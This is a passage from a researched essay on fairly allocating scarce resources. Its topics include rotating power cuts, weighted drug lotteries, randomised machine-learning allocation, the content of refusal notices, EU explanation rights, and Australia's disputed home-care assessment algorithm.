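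Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 megawatts in the earlier rotation belong to data centres. If they take turns like everyone else, each feeder is off for 9.6 hours a day. If they stay off throughout, the other feeders have to shed only 1,000 of their 4,000 megawatts, and their outage falls to 6 hours a day.

Data centres that share a site with an existing power station face a stricter rule. In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) applied it to a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). The data centre must disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. ERCOT must give an hour's notice "when practicable".

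The companies objected that a neighbouring data centre already had to disconnect, so a 265.5-megawatt wind farm was now tied to 525.5 megawatts of cuts. The commission answered that if only one data centre shut down, the other would use the wind power the grid needed. The developer also argued that sudden shutdowns could damage hardware and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection.

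That reasoning is persuasive for new data centres, because their owners know the terms before they build and can buy batteries or generators. It would be weaker if a state imposed the same terms on a factory that had been running for decades. It is uncertain how much load the rules will cover. ERCOT had more than 233 gigawatts of pending applications from large users, and in August 2026 the governor ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, which delayed the next round of connection studies.

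### Drawing lots for scarce drugs

Rotation works for electricity because people can go without it for a few hours. Patients cannot share a single course of a drug by taking turns, and a patient who is promised next month's supply may die before it arrives. A lottery instead gives each patient a chance of receiving the drug.

The least controversial use of a lottery is to break ties. *Lottery or Triage?* cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that recommended random allocation among COVID-19 patients with similar prognoses. How often the lottery is used depends on what counts as similar. A score calculated to two decimal places rarely produces a tie, while broad bands produce them often. New York's ventilator protocol used broad bands, and it became mostly a lottery when researchers tried it on patients in Rochester.

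Lotteries can also replace first come, first served. When the antiviral drug remdesivir was scarce, some American states sent it to whichever hospitals asked for it, according to *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation*. That favours patients whose doctors hear about a drug early and fill in forms quickly. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) proposed a weighted lottery instead, in which some patients have better odds than others.

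The hospital first divides the number of courses by the number of eligible patients it expects. With 25 courses and 100 patients, the basic chance is 25%. It then adjusts this for each patient:

chance = basic chance × (1 + 0.25 if from a disadvantaged area + 0.25 if an essential worker − 0.5 if likely to die within a year from another condition)

An essential worker has a chance of about 31%, or 38% if she also lives in a disadvantaged area. Someone with less than a year to live has a chance of about 13%. Staff then draw a random number from 1 to 100 for each patient, in front of two witnesses. They offer the drug to a patient with a 31% chance if the number is 31 or lower. Each patient enters once, and the hospital records the number and the threshold.

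The procedure is easy to follow, but it can select more patients than there are courses. Suppose that 40 of the 100 patients have one upward adjustment, 10 have the downward one and 50 have none. The expected number of winners is then 26.25, for 25 courses. Dividing the basic chance by the average weight, here 1.05, would bring the expected number down to 25. Drawing separately for each patient is a bigger problem, because even if all 100 had exactly a 25% chance, there would be more than 25 winners about 45% of the time. Hospitals may recalculate the chances as supplies change, but then a patient's odds depend partly on how many earlier patients won.

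A hospital can avoid this if it knows all the candidates in advance and draws a fixed number of them. UPMC, the university's hospital system, did so in December 2021 with an antibody treatment that protects people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. According to *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023), UPMC had 450 doses and more than 200,000 patients who might qualify. It limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients at highest risk and entered the 1,800 from disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice.

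Patients from those neighbourhoods won 131 of the 450 doses, or 29%, compared with about 17% in simulated lotteries without the extra entries. Black patients won 41, about nine more than they would have won on average without weighting. But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Many declined it, some never answered the phone and others were ineligible at the time.

Of the 41 Black winners, 3 received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 White winners. Among all entrants, about 0.4% of Black patients and 1.2% of White patients received it. The numbers are small and come from one draw in one hospital system, but they show that a fair draw can still lead to unequal treatment if the steps after it fail. An allocator that uses a lottery should track who receives the resource as well as who wins the draw.

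UPMC repeated the draw as new doses arrived, and within about two months it had offered the drug to everyone in the highest-risk group, so losing the first draw only delayed the offer.

### Should machine-learning systems include randomness?

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that lotteries should be common wherever a model decides who gets something scarce. Their first reason comes from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, each should have an equal chance. It would be strange, then, if a patient with a slightly weaker claim had no chance. Broome concludes that people with stronger claims should have better odds, but that a weaker claim should still give someone some chance.

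In the simplest version of such a lottery, each person's chance in a round is their claim divided by the sum of everyone's claims. If one unit is available and four people have claims of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If there are more units, the winner drops out and the others draw again.

Uncertainty is a second reason to use lotteries. Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about a particular person, so a refusal may depend on which model the developers happened to choose. The harm grows when many organisations use similar models. If three employers each interview the top 25% of the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each employer instead picked 25% of applicants by a separate, unweighted lottery, about 42% (0.75³) would get none. The number of interviews would be the same, but more applicants would get at least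 one.

This last benefit is smaller for a waiting list. Someone who gets a liver leaves the list, so the same person does not keep winning, and the next patient moves up. A lottery would still help patients who score just below the cutoff round after round.

One obvious objection to lotteries is that they ignore real differences in need. Jain and colleagues take a version of this objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, who says it would be very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won over a patient with a 99% chance. A weighted lottery makes this unlikely when there are only two patients, but not when there are many with weak claims. If one patient with a claim of 0.99 competes against 99 patients with claims of 0.01, the first patient has only a 50% chance of winning.

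Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery around the cutoff. Suppose there are 80 applicants and 20 units. The top 10 get units without a draw, those ranked 11 to 30 enter a weighted lottery for the other 10, and the remaining 50 get nothing. This deals with Hooker's case but gives up part of Broome's principle, because the lowest-ranked people are still refused every time. Some of them may be ranked low because the model knows little about them.

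They tested the idea on Swiss data from 2003, using models to pick people who would remain unemployed for at least a year. When the models chose the top 25%, about 63% of those chosen stayed unemployed that long. A partial lottery for half the places lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points. A more targeted version trains 11 models on different samples of the data, accepts everyone whom all 11 put in the top group, and draws lots among those on whom they disagree. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of places and lowered the share by only 0.2 points.

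Those losses are small partly because the models were not very good. About 44% of people in the data stayed unemployed for a year, so picking people at random would have been right 44% of the time, compared with 63% for the models. A lottery loses more accuracy when the score separates people more sharply. A loss of 0.8 points misplaces 8 more units in every 1,000, which may be acceptable for training courses but is much harder to defend for ventilators.

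So the objection defeats a lottery among people whose needs clearly differ, but it has little force when their scores are too close to show who needs more. An allocator should rank people when the difference between their scores is larger than the model's likely error, and draw lots when it is smaller. Retraining the model on different samples roughly estimates that error, but it misses any mistake that all the retrained models share, such as a badly chosen target.

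Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from their recommendation to randomize, because each defendant's case has to be judged separately rather than compared with others. The same reasoning rules out lotteries in eligibility decisions. If everyone who meets the conditions of a benefit is entitled to it, an uncertain record is a reason to check the facts.

### What a refused person can be told

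With rotation, a utility can tell a household when its power will go off and when it will come back. This information is useful only if it is accurate, so a utility that can no longer rotate its cuts should announce that immediately. Otherwise, a family expecting heat within the hour may stay in a freezing house instead of looking for somewhere warm.

After a lottery, staff can tell a patient what their chance was. A script in *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (McCreary, 2024) has staff tell a relative, "Your grandmother was not selected by the lottery to receive Remdesivir." This is honest and doesn't suggest that she was unsuitable for the drug. Because the Pittsburgh procedure records the threshold and the number drawn, staff could add that her chance was 31 in 100 and that the number drawn was 58. They should also say whether there will be another draw. In the remdesivir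 lottery, patients could not re-enter the next day, and staff would reconsider them only if supplies improved significantly.

Refusals in a partial lottery need more careful wording. Of the 60 people refused in the example above, only 10 lost a draw. The other 50 ranked too low to enter it, so telling them they had been unlucky would be false.

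## What a refusal notice should say

A refusal based on a score takes more explaining than one based on a lottery, because it depends on the person's data, the rules and the other applicants.

Suppose a council offers respite care, a short stay in a care home that gives a family carer a rest. This quarter it has 40 places and 112 applicants who qualify. It ranks them by a fixed score: up to 50 points for the needs of the person at home, one point for every two hours of care the applicant provides each week (up to 30 points), and one point for each month on the list (up to 20 points). A woman who looks after her husband has 38 points for his needs, 22 for her 44 hours of care and 6 for waiting. Her total of 66 ranks her 51st, below the cutoff of 70 points.

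A notice can serve four purposes for her.

| Purpose | Her question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Why did I not get a place? | The number of places and applicants, and how the council ranks people |
| Recourse | Can I do anything to get one next time? | Steps she could take, and how likely they are to work |
| Contestation | Did the council make a mistake? | The data on file, her points and the cutoff |
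| Planning | What should I do in the meantime? | The next decision date, her prospects and other help |

A single explanation rarely does all of this. Suppose the council writes, "You would have got a place if you had provided ten more hours of care a week." This is true, because ten more hours would have added 5 points and brought her score to 71. But it doesn't mention the other applicants or explain why the council counts hours. It is also bad advice, since she would have to provide more care to get a break, and it doesn't help her plan for the winter. It could help her contest the refusal, but only if it happened to mention a detail the council had got wrong. If she wrote 54 hours on the form and a clerk typed 44, she would notice that something was wrong. If the council had written about her husband's needs instead, the notice would not have revealed the error.

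### "You would have been accepted if..."

The council's sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in someone's data that would have led to a different decision. A typical example is that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Software usually finds these explanations by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that would change the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes this as the standard way in machine learning to help people understand a decision and change the next one. Such explanations are easy to produce, most people can follow them, and the company doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

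There is a good moral argument for giving people this information. People make plans that depend for years on the decisions of banks, colleges and public offices, and Alfano (2023), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argues that they can do so with confidence only if they know they could reverse a bad decision. He concludes that when an algorithm refuses someone something significant, that person should always get at least one way to reverse the decision that they could reasonably be expected to follow. An allocator can usually provide this when it refuses someone as ineligible. For example, if a benefit has an income limit but no cap on the number of recipients, anyone whose income falls below the limit can have it.

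When a request is refused because of scarcity, explaining what would have changed the decision may not show the applicant how to succeed next time, because the cutoff will probably have moved by then. When the score measures need, the applicant would often have had to be worse off to succeed. It may be true that a liver patient would have received the liver if her disease had been more advanced, but telling her so in a letter would be cruel and would give her no useful advice.

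The most informative counterfactual may concern the number of places rather than the applicant. The carer would have had a place if the council had paid for 11 more. She cannot change that by herself, but she could raise it with her councillor. If the council instead tells all 72 refused carers how they could have scored higher, every letter describes a personal shortfall without mentioning the number of places.

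Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects more broadly that counterfactuals put the responsibility for a refusal on the person refused and give the state more power over that person's life. She imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, from arriving on time for appointments to moving house. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and no way to judge whether the advice made sense. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but she would rather have officials justify how the whole system distributes benefits and burdens, in terms the public can debate. That seems the right way to help people understand a refusal under scarcity, but a carer whose hours someone mistyped also needs to see her own figures.

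### Advice when places are limited

An office refuses 20 people a place on a training programme and tells each of them to reach a score of 70. All 20 do so by taking evening classes. The next round has 5 places, so the office refuses 15 of them again.

Each letter was true on its own, because any one of the 20 who reached 70 alone would have got a place, but the letters could not all come true. If the office breaks ties by lot, an applicant who reaches 70 is sure of a place when only 5 people do so. The chance falls to 50% when 10 people reach 70 and 25% when all 20 do, before counting any new applicants. If each person spends 100 hours on the classes, the group spends 2,000 hours competing for 5 places that would have gone to 5 of them anyway. If the classes are worth taking for their own sake, the office should recommend them for that reason.

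The usual definition of recourse leaves this problem out. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, whose welfare gap appeared earlier, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi define the cost of recourse for person i with provider j as:

cᵢⱼ = min cost(a; xᵢ), over all a in A(xᵢ) for which hⱼ(xᵢ + a) = +1

Here xᵢ is the person's data, a is a set of changes to it, and A(xᵢ) contains the changes the person could feasibly make. The provider's rule hⱼ gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. The formula picks the set of changes that takes the least effort to turn a refusal into an acceptance. It doesn't include other applicants, so 20 separate calculations can each be correct and still mislead the group.

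To bring the others in, Khotanlou and colleagues turn each cost into a weight, wᵢⱼ = e^(−γcᵢⱼ), so that easier changes count for more. The parameter γ sets how much more. A central planner then chooses the matches zᵢⱼ, each of which is 0 or 1, to solve this problem:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for each person and Σᵢ zᵢⱼ ≤ kⱼ for each provider

Each person gets at most one place, and provider j accepts at most kⱼ people. If there are more people than places, some people stay unmatched however the planner distributes the places.

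The model also tends to leave out the people for whom change is hardest. Suppose three people want two places with one provider, their costs are 0.5, 1 and 2, and γ is 1. Their weights are about 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14, so the planner matches the first two and leaves out the third. Khotanlou and colleagues offer a version that favours worse-off people by raising each person's welfare to a power α between 0 and 1 before summing. In a test on COMPAS, a widely used set of records on American defendants, this raised the lowest welfare among matched people from about 0.06 to 0.12 and reduced total welfare by only 3.4%.

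That measure excludes anyone without a match. With a single provider, raising the weights to a power doesn't change their order, so the same person would still miss out. The main experiments also set total capacity equal to the number of people, so there was no overall shortage. The model is therefore more useful for allocating places when there are enough than for deciding what to tell people when there are too few.

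The training office could apply the same logic and advise only 5 of the 20. It would keep its promises as long as no one else overtook those 5, but it would in effect have chosen the winners months early without announcing it. It would be fairer to tell all 20 how many places the office expects and how many people are competing for them. Even this estimate can go out of date. Khotanlou and colleagues cite a simulation by Fonseca and colleagues in which advice that looked promising at first could stop working as new people joined the competition. To make a firm promise, an office has to reserve a place for the person who receives it.

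### Evidence that a refusal was wrong

Huang and Grote show that recourse and contestation need different facts. In one of their examples, a model rejects a man called Kenji but would have hired him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Kenji can work on getting more experience, while the counterfactual about race gives him grounds for a complaint, because he can't change his race and the employer should not have considered it. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

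Checking for discrimination in this way takes many counterfactuals. A model might refuse a non-white woman and still refuse her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. The organisation also chooses which counterfactuals to send, and it has little reason to choose one that exposes its mistake. A much simpler remedy for clerical errors is to show people the data on file and ask whether it is right.

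Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) are more critical of explanations in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They examine counterfactuals and two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person's data to show whether each fact made the result more or less likely. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases.

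Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. She finds this absurd. If she is right, the model makes errors on some cases similar to hers, though its decision about her may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a finding like this does not justify overturning the decision, since nearly every model makes errors somewhere. Intuitions can also be wrong. For example, a very high income may go with unstable earnings and therefore a lower chance of repayment.

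Huang and Grote set a lower standard, requiring only evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and so triggers a review. A strange explanation might sometimes meet that standard, so the two papers' positions are closer than they look. Neither paper supports the common assumption that sending someone a counterfactual gives them what they need to contest a refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that refused people get three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity. Suppose 100 such models assess an applicant, and 70 would refuse her while 30 would accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models got it wrong. In general, the estimated chance of error is at least:

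θ = min(share of models that accept, share of models that refuse)

Another kind of evidence is an error on file that would change the result if corrected. The last is relevant information that was missing from the model's input, such as the early drafts a student accused of cheating can show her professor.

All three work best when there is a fixed standard, and scarcity weakens each of them. If the carer provides 54 hours of care, not the recorded 44, her correct score is 71 and the council wrongly refused her. If she provides 48, her score is 68 and the refusal stands, although the record was wrong. She can tell whether the error changed the decision only if the notice gives her both the score and the cutoff.

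Disagreement between models is harder to use. If 30 models out of 100 would give her a place, each would take that place from someone who got one. The disagreement is a better argument for a partial lottery around the cutoff than for giving her a place. Facts left out of the model are hard to use for a similar reason, because other people on the list may have equally strong facts that nobody asked them about.

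### Models that nobody can explain

Anyone can check the council's points by hand. With some machine-learning models, even the developers cannot explain why a particular person got their score, and people disagree about whether such models should be used to help allocate scarce resources.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for accepting opaque models in medicine, which Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) present and then dispute in *“Just” accuracy?*. Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without fully knowing how they work, because patients benefit from them. London thinks medical AI should meet the same standard. He would have developers prove that it is accurate, without requiring an explanation that medicine often cannot give for its other tools. Requiring one may also do harm if it forces a hospital to use a less accurate model,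 and in organ allocation a worse prediction can shorten someone's life by years.

Rueda and colleagues reply that a fair allocation depends on the procedure as well as the outcome. Their example is liver transplants. MELD needs only three blood results, and the UK's score is much longer, but its weights are known. Neural networks may predict more accurately how long a transplanted liver will last, but they do not show how much each fact counted. Developers can leave out a patient's ethnicity or address, but the network may still infer them from a combination of clinical facts. A patient who might die because of the ranking would have no way to find out what it was based on, and it would be hard to hold anyone responsible.

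They do not rule out opaque models. They would more readily accept an opaque model where it only sets the order in which people get the resource and everyone eventually gets it. They also want hospitals to treat a prediction as advice, and to tell patients why the hospital adopted the model and which ethical criteria guide the allocation.

The comparison with drugs is the weak point in London's argument. Someone who takes lithium accepts a risk for their own benefit and can stop, whereas someone refused a liver bears a loss for another person's benefit. Accuracy also depends on what the model is meant to predict. A perfect five-year forecast would still have ranked many younger liver patients low. But Rueda and colleagues worry too little about models that only set the order of treatment, since patients can die or become too ill for treatment while they wait.

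Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think both sides ask for the wrong thing. Methods like LIME build a simple substitute for the model after the decision has been made and do not reveal what drove that decision. Babic and colleagues say a refused person is owed a justification, meaning reasons that make the decision morally acceptable. They compare this to an appeals court, which asks whether a judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to find out what the judge was thinking.

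Babic and colleagues imagine a kidney patient called Tom, who wants to know why he is so low in the queue. A justification would refer to his need, the chance that a transplant would succeed and how he compares with other patients. In an extreme version, 50 older White patients in poor health hold the first 50 positions, 50 young Black patients in good health hold the rest, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify that order, however well a technician explained the calculation. They consider scarce resources one of the strongest cases for requiring justifications, partly because decision-makers who have to give reasons expose themselves to criticism.

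This is the right demand to make of a rule, but it doesn't cover mistakes about Tom himself. Even under a perfectly justified rule, he could be 57th because someone mistyped his blood results. Another of their examples supports more transparency than they intend. In it, an otherwise fair organ allocation algorithm penalises patients who drive red sports cars, and anyone who learns this stops trusting it. They conclude, correctly, that understanding a system is not enough to make people trust it. But someone had to look inside the algorithm, or test it carefully from outside, to discover the penalty.

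An allocator should use an opaque model only if outsiders have tested it and it predicts clearly better than a model people can follow. Even then, the model should supply only a prediction, such as a risk of death, and a published rule should turn that prediction into a place in the priority order. The notice can then state the prediction, the data behind it and the rule, even if nobody can explain how the model got from the data to the prediction.

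### What the law requires

In the United States, the constitutional duty to give notice applies when government takes away something a person is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a chance to be heard, before their payments stop. Idaho's budget letters fell short because they gave a lower figure and no reason for it. People refused because of scarcity have weaker protection. *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) requires a legitimate claim of entitlement to the benefit, not just a need or desire for it. Someone on a waiting list may therefore have no constitutional right to reasons for a refusal. Private hospitals generally fall outside these rules, though other laws may apply to them.

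The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers more organisations. Under Article 15, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

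In February 2025, the EU's highest court explained what meaningful information is. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

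The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. An allocator that does this after a scarcity refusal should add that the statement assumes the same competitors and number of places. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR also gives people a right to learn how much their results would vary between equally good models, which goes beyond what the court said in this case.

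Article 15 helps only when someone asks, and Article 22 may not apply if a person makes a real decision with the software's help. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* fills part of this gap with a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk AI system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that the right applies even when a human is involved, but not to safety systems for supplies such as electricity and water. Software that only carries out rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, so Article 86 probably wouldn't cover the council's points score.

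Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that, shortly before that date, the EU postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk, so people will probably not be able to rely on Article 86 before then. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules.

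### Reasons to say less

A detailed notice can help people cheat. Once the carer knows she missed the cutoff by 4 points and that two hours of care are worth a point, she can work out that claiming 8 more hours would bring her up to the cutoff. Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people find this kind of manipulation easier, so more openness could widen inequality.

Keeping the score secret is a poor defence, because anyone who handles many applications will work out how the scoring works. Secrecy then protects the system mainly from people without a well-informed adviser. The council could ask for evidence when someone reports more hours after a refusal, and check a sample of all claims. It should give fewer points for facts it can't reasonably verify. It can fairly keep its fraud detection methods secret.

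The privacy of other applicants is a stronger reason for restraint, because the cutoff is always somebody's score. Publishing a cutoff of 70 reveals little about any one person when 40 people get places, but when a single liver becomes available, the cutoff is the recipient's score, and others on the ward may know who had surgery that night. In such cases the allocator can publish the range of successful scores over several months. It should never tell one patient what was wrong with another, even if that is the real reason the other patient ranked higher.

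Neither concern justifies withholding a person's own data and score. An allocator that considers a model's inner workings commercially sensitive can still give the facts it used and the result.

### A weak notice and a good one

Here is the kind of letter the carer might receive:

> Thank you for applying for respite care. Our assessment system has determined that you do not currently meet the criteria for a place. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to succeed. You are welcome to apply again.

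The second sentence is false, because she does meet the criteria. She has no figures to check, so she will never discover that a clerk typed 44 instead of 54. The invitation to apply again could harm her if a new application restarts her time on the list and erases the 6 points she has for waiting.

A good notice for the same refusal could read:

> You qualify for respite care, but we do not have a place for you this quarter. We had 40 places for the 112 qualifying people who applied, and we offered them to the people with the most points. The lowest score that received an offer was 70, and yours was 66. The reason code is "qualified, no places left". You have 38 points for your husband's needs, based on our assessment of 14 September, 22 for the care you provide, which we recorded as 44 hours a week, and 6 for six months on the list. Our points guide explains how we count points and why,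 and we can send you a copy. Our next decision is on 1 March 2027. You are still on the list and do not need to apply again. You will have 3 more points for waiting by then, so your score will be 69 if nothing else changes. The lowest successful scores in the last four rounds were 67, 71, 68 and 70, so we cannot promise that 69 will be enough. Please do not take on more care to gain points. If your husband's needs change, or you have to provide more care, please tell us and we will update your score. If any of these facts are wrong, or you think we did not follow our rules, you can phone or write to us by 12 January to ask for a review. A member of staff who had no part in this decision will carry it out. While you wait, we can send a sitter for four hours a week, with no waiting list. If you become ill, you can call our emergency care line at any time.

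The letter lists four past cutoffs because a single figure looks like a target. She can see that 69 would have been enough in two of the last four rounds, and decide whether to ask her sister to come and stay in March. The sentence about taking on more care is necessary because the points formula rewards doing so. If the council finds that many carers are giving up paid help to improve their scores, it needs to change the formula as well as the letter.

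Some allocators will need an alternative to sending a notice after every refusal. A liver patient may be passed over in many match runs in a month, and a letter after each one would be hard to bear. She could instead receive a monthly statement with her current score, the data used to calculate it and the range of scores at which patients with her blood group received offers. Her doctors could go through it with her, and she could choose not to receive it.

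## Exceptions and human override

The carer's score could misrepresent her need even if every figure in her letter is correct. For example, her husband might have dementia and wake her five times a night. The council's form records only how many hours of care she provides, so she would get the same points as someone who provides 44 hours and sleeps well.

A rule can use only the facts its designers chose to collect, and it treats everyone with the same facts alike. Suppose 100 people give identical answers on a home-care form, but 90 of them need 18 hours of help a week and ten need 38 for a reason the form doesn't cover. A rule that gives everyone the average of 20 hours leaves those ten with little more than half of what they need. The designers could add a question to identify them, but each new question splits past applicants into smaller groups, which makes the estimates less reliable,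 and some condition will always turn up that nobody thought of. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a general law goes wrong in some cases because it is general, and that a judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have done if present.

An allocator can handle such cases in four ways. It can list exceptions in the rule, which makes them predictable but covers only the cases someone foresaw. It can let people apply to a panel, which is slower and favours those who can get someone to write a good letter for them. It can let the assessor who met the person override the result, but this may bring back the disagreements between assessors that the rule was meant to remove. Or the software can refer the case to a person, which works only if it can detect unusual cases. Australia abolished assessors' overrides in its home-care system in 2025 and has been adding other ways to handle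 exceptions for much of the time since.

### How the Australian tool decides

Support at Home pays for help such as nursing, cleaning and showering so that older Australians can stay in their homes. An assessor visits or phones the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool's algorithm as rules-based, so it is not machine learning. One set of rules turns the answers into one of eight funding levels, which at launch ranged from about A$10,700 to about A$78,100 a year. A separate set puts the person in one of four priority categories, from urgent to standard, which determine how soon the funding starts. A low funding level or priority can therefore leave an approved person with too little care or a long wait for it. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting just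 for an assessment.

Assessors could override the tool in its first small trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people, and the health department promised in early guidance to keep the override. In the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove it, and the ban took effect on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act.

*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, describes a 2026 Senate hearing at which Senator David Pocock asked what the official who signs off an assessment was for. Julia Atkinson, from the department, said that official checks whether the tool has been filled in properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm", she said, and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. Assessors can also type notes to help them write a support plan, but the algorithm does not use these notes. A fact that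 the tool's questions don't cover therefore cannot affect the person's funding or place in the queue.

The government's main argument is consistency. Greg Pugh, another official, told the hearing that people with similar needs used to get very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved roughly 20% to 25% of packages at the highest of the four old levels, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in need could explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion that people had received under the old scheme but not spent. AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* describes a sum of that size as wrongly allocated, which goes too far, because some people may have been saving for a bad month or unable to find a care worker.

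The consistency argument is stronger when the budget is fixed. Suppose a region has A$3 million, enough for 100 people at an average of A$30,000. If assessors give 20 people they have visited at home an extra A$15,000 each, that uses up A$300,000, and ten people further down the queue, whom the assessors will never meet, get nothing.

Banning the override doesn't remove judgement from the system. Assessors still have to choose which box describes a person who can dress herself only on good days, and two assessors may choose differently. Assessors conducted about 24% of assessments by phone.

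### Complaints and a partial retreat

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that people made 989 requests for a review between November 2025 and early June 2026. They made 170 in the whole previous financial year under the old system, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. Publicity may account for some of the increase.

By then the department had finished 606 reviews. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. Those 132 decisions were 22% of all finished reviews, but 59% of the reviews in which the department upheld, changed or set aside a decision. Earlier in the year it had told the Senate that 24 of 181 finished reviews, or 13%, had led to a different decision. As with Idaho's budget reviews, none of these percentages is the tool's error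 rate, and frail people with nobody to help them may never ask for a review.

The tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent the cases of people with motor neurone disease were, although the disease can take someone from walking to needing help with everything within months. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for them. This listed exception is sensible, but it does not cover someone with a different disease that progresses just as fast. Craig Gear, who runs the Older Persons Advocacy Network, wants the system to take account of how a person's condition is changing as well as how they are on the day.

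The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases, which lets assessors change the tool's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. This compromise is awkward because it gives an assessor who is sure the result is wrong a reason to choose worse answers than the true ones until the tool produces the right funding level. That might help the person, but the false answers would stay in the record and would mislead anyone who later used the data to improve the algorithm. An open override would at least let her correct the funding without falsifying the answers.

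Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change the home care algorithm's result. It would also require notices to explain how the algorithm was used and give everyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they think the result was wrong. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill against the votes of the governing Labor party, and that the minister promised to devise his own form of oversight. The bill had not changed the law by late October.

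An earlier Senate inquiry addressed the shortage itself. Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery* recommended extra packages for the more than 200,000 people waiting for a package or an assessment, and asked the government to work towards ending the rationing of care packages. Ending rationing would make the priority categories largely unnecessary, though the tool would still set each person's funding.

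### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) had already used one man's complaint to explain why agencies should be willing to check automated decisions.

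The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), public information did not adequately explain how answers become results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that unlawfully demanded money from people on benefits by averaging their incomes. One was to offer a way to seek review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

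The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing the responsible official to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had also admitted that nobody was consulted on the final algorithm.

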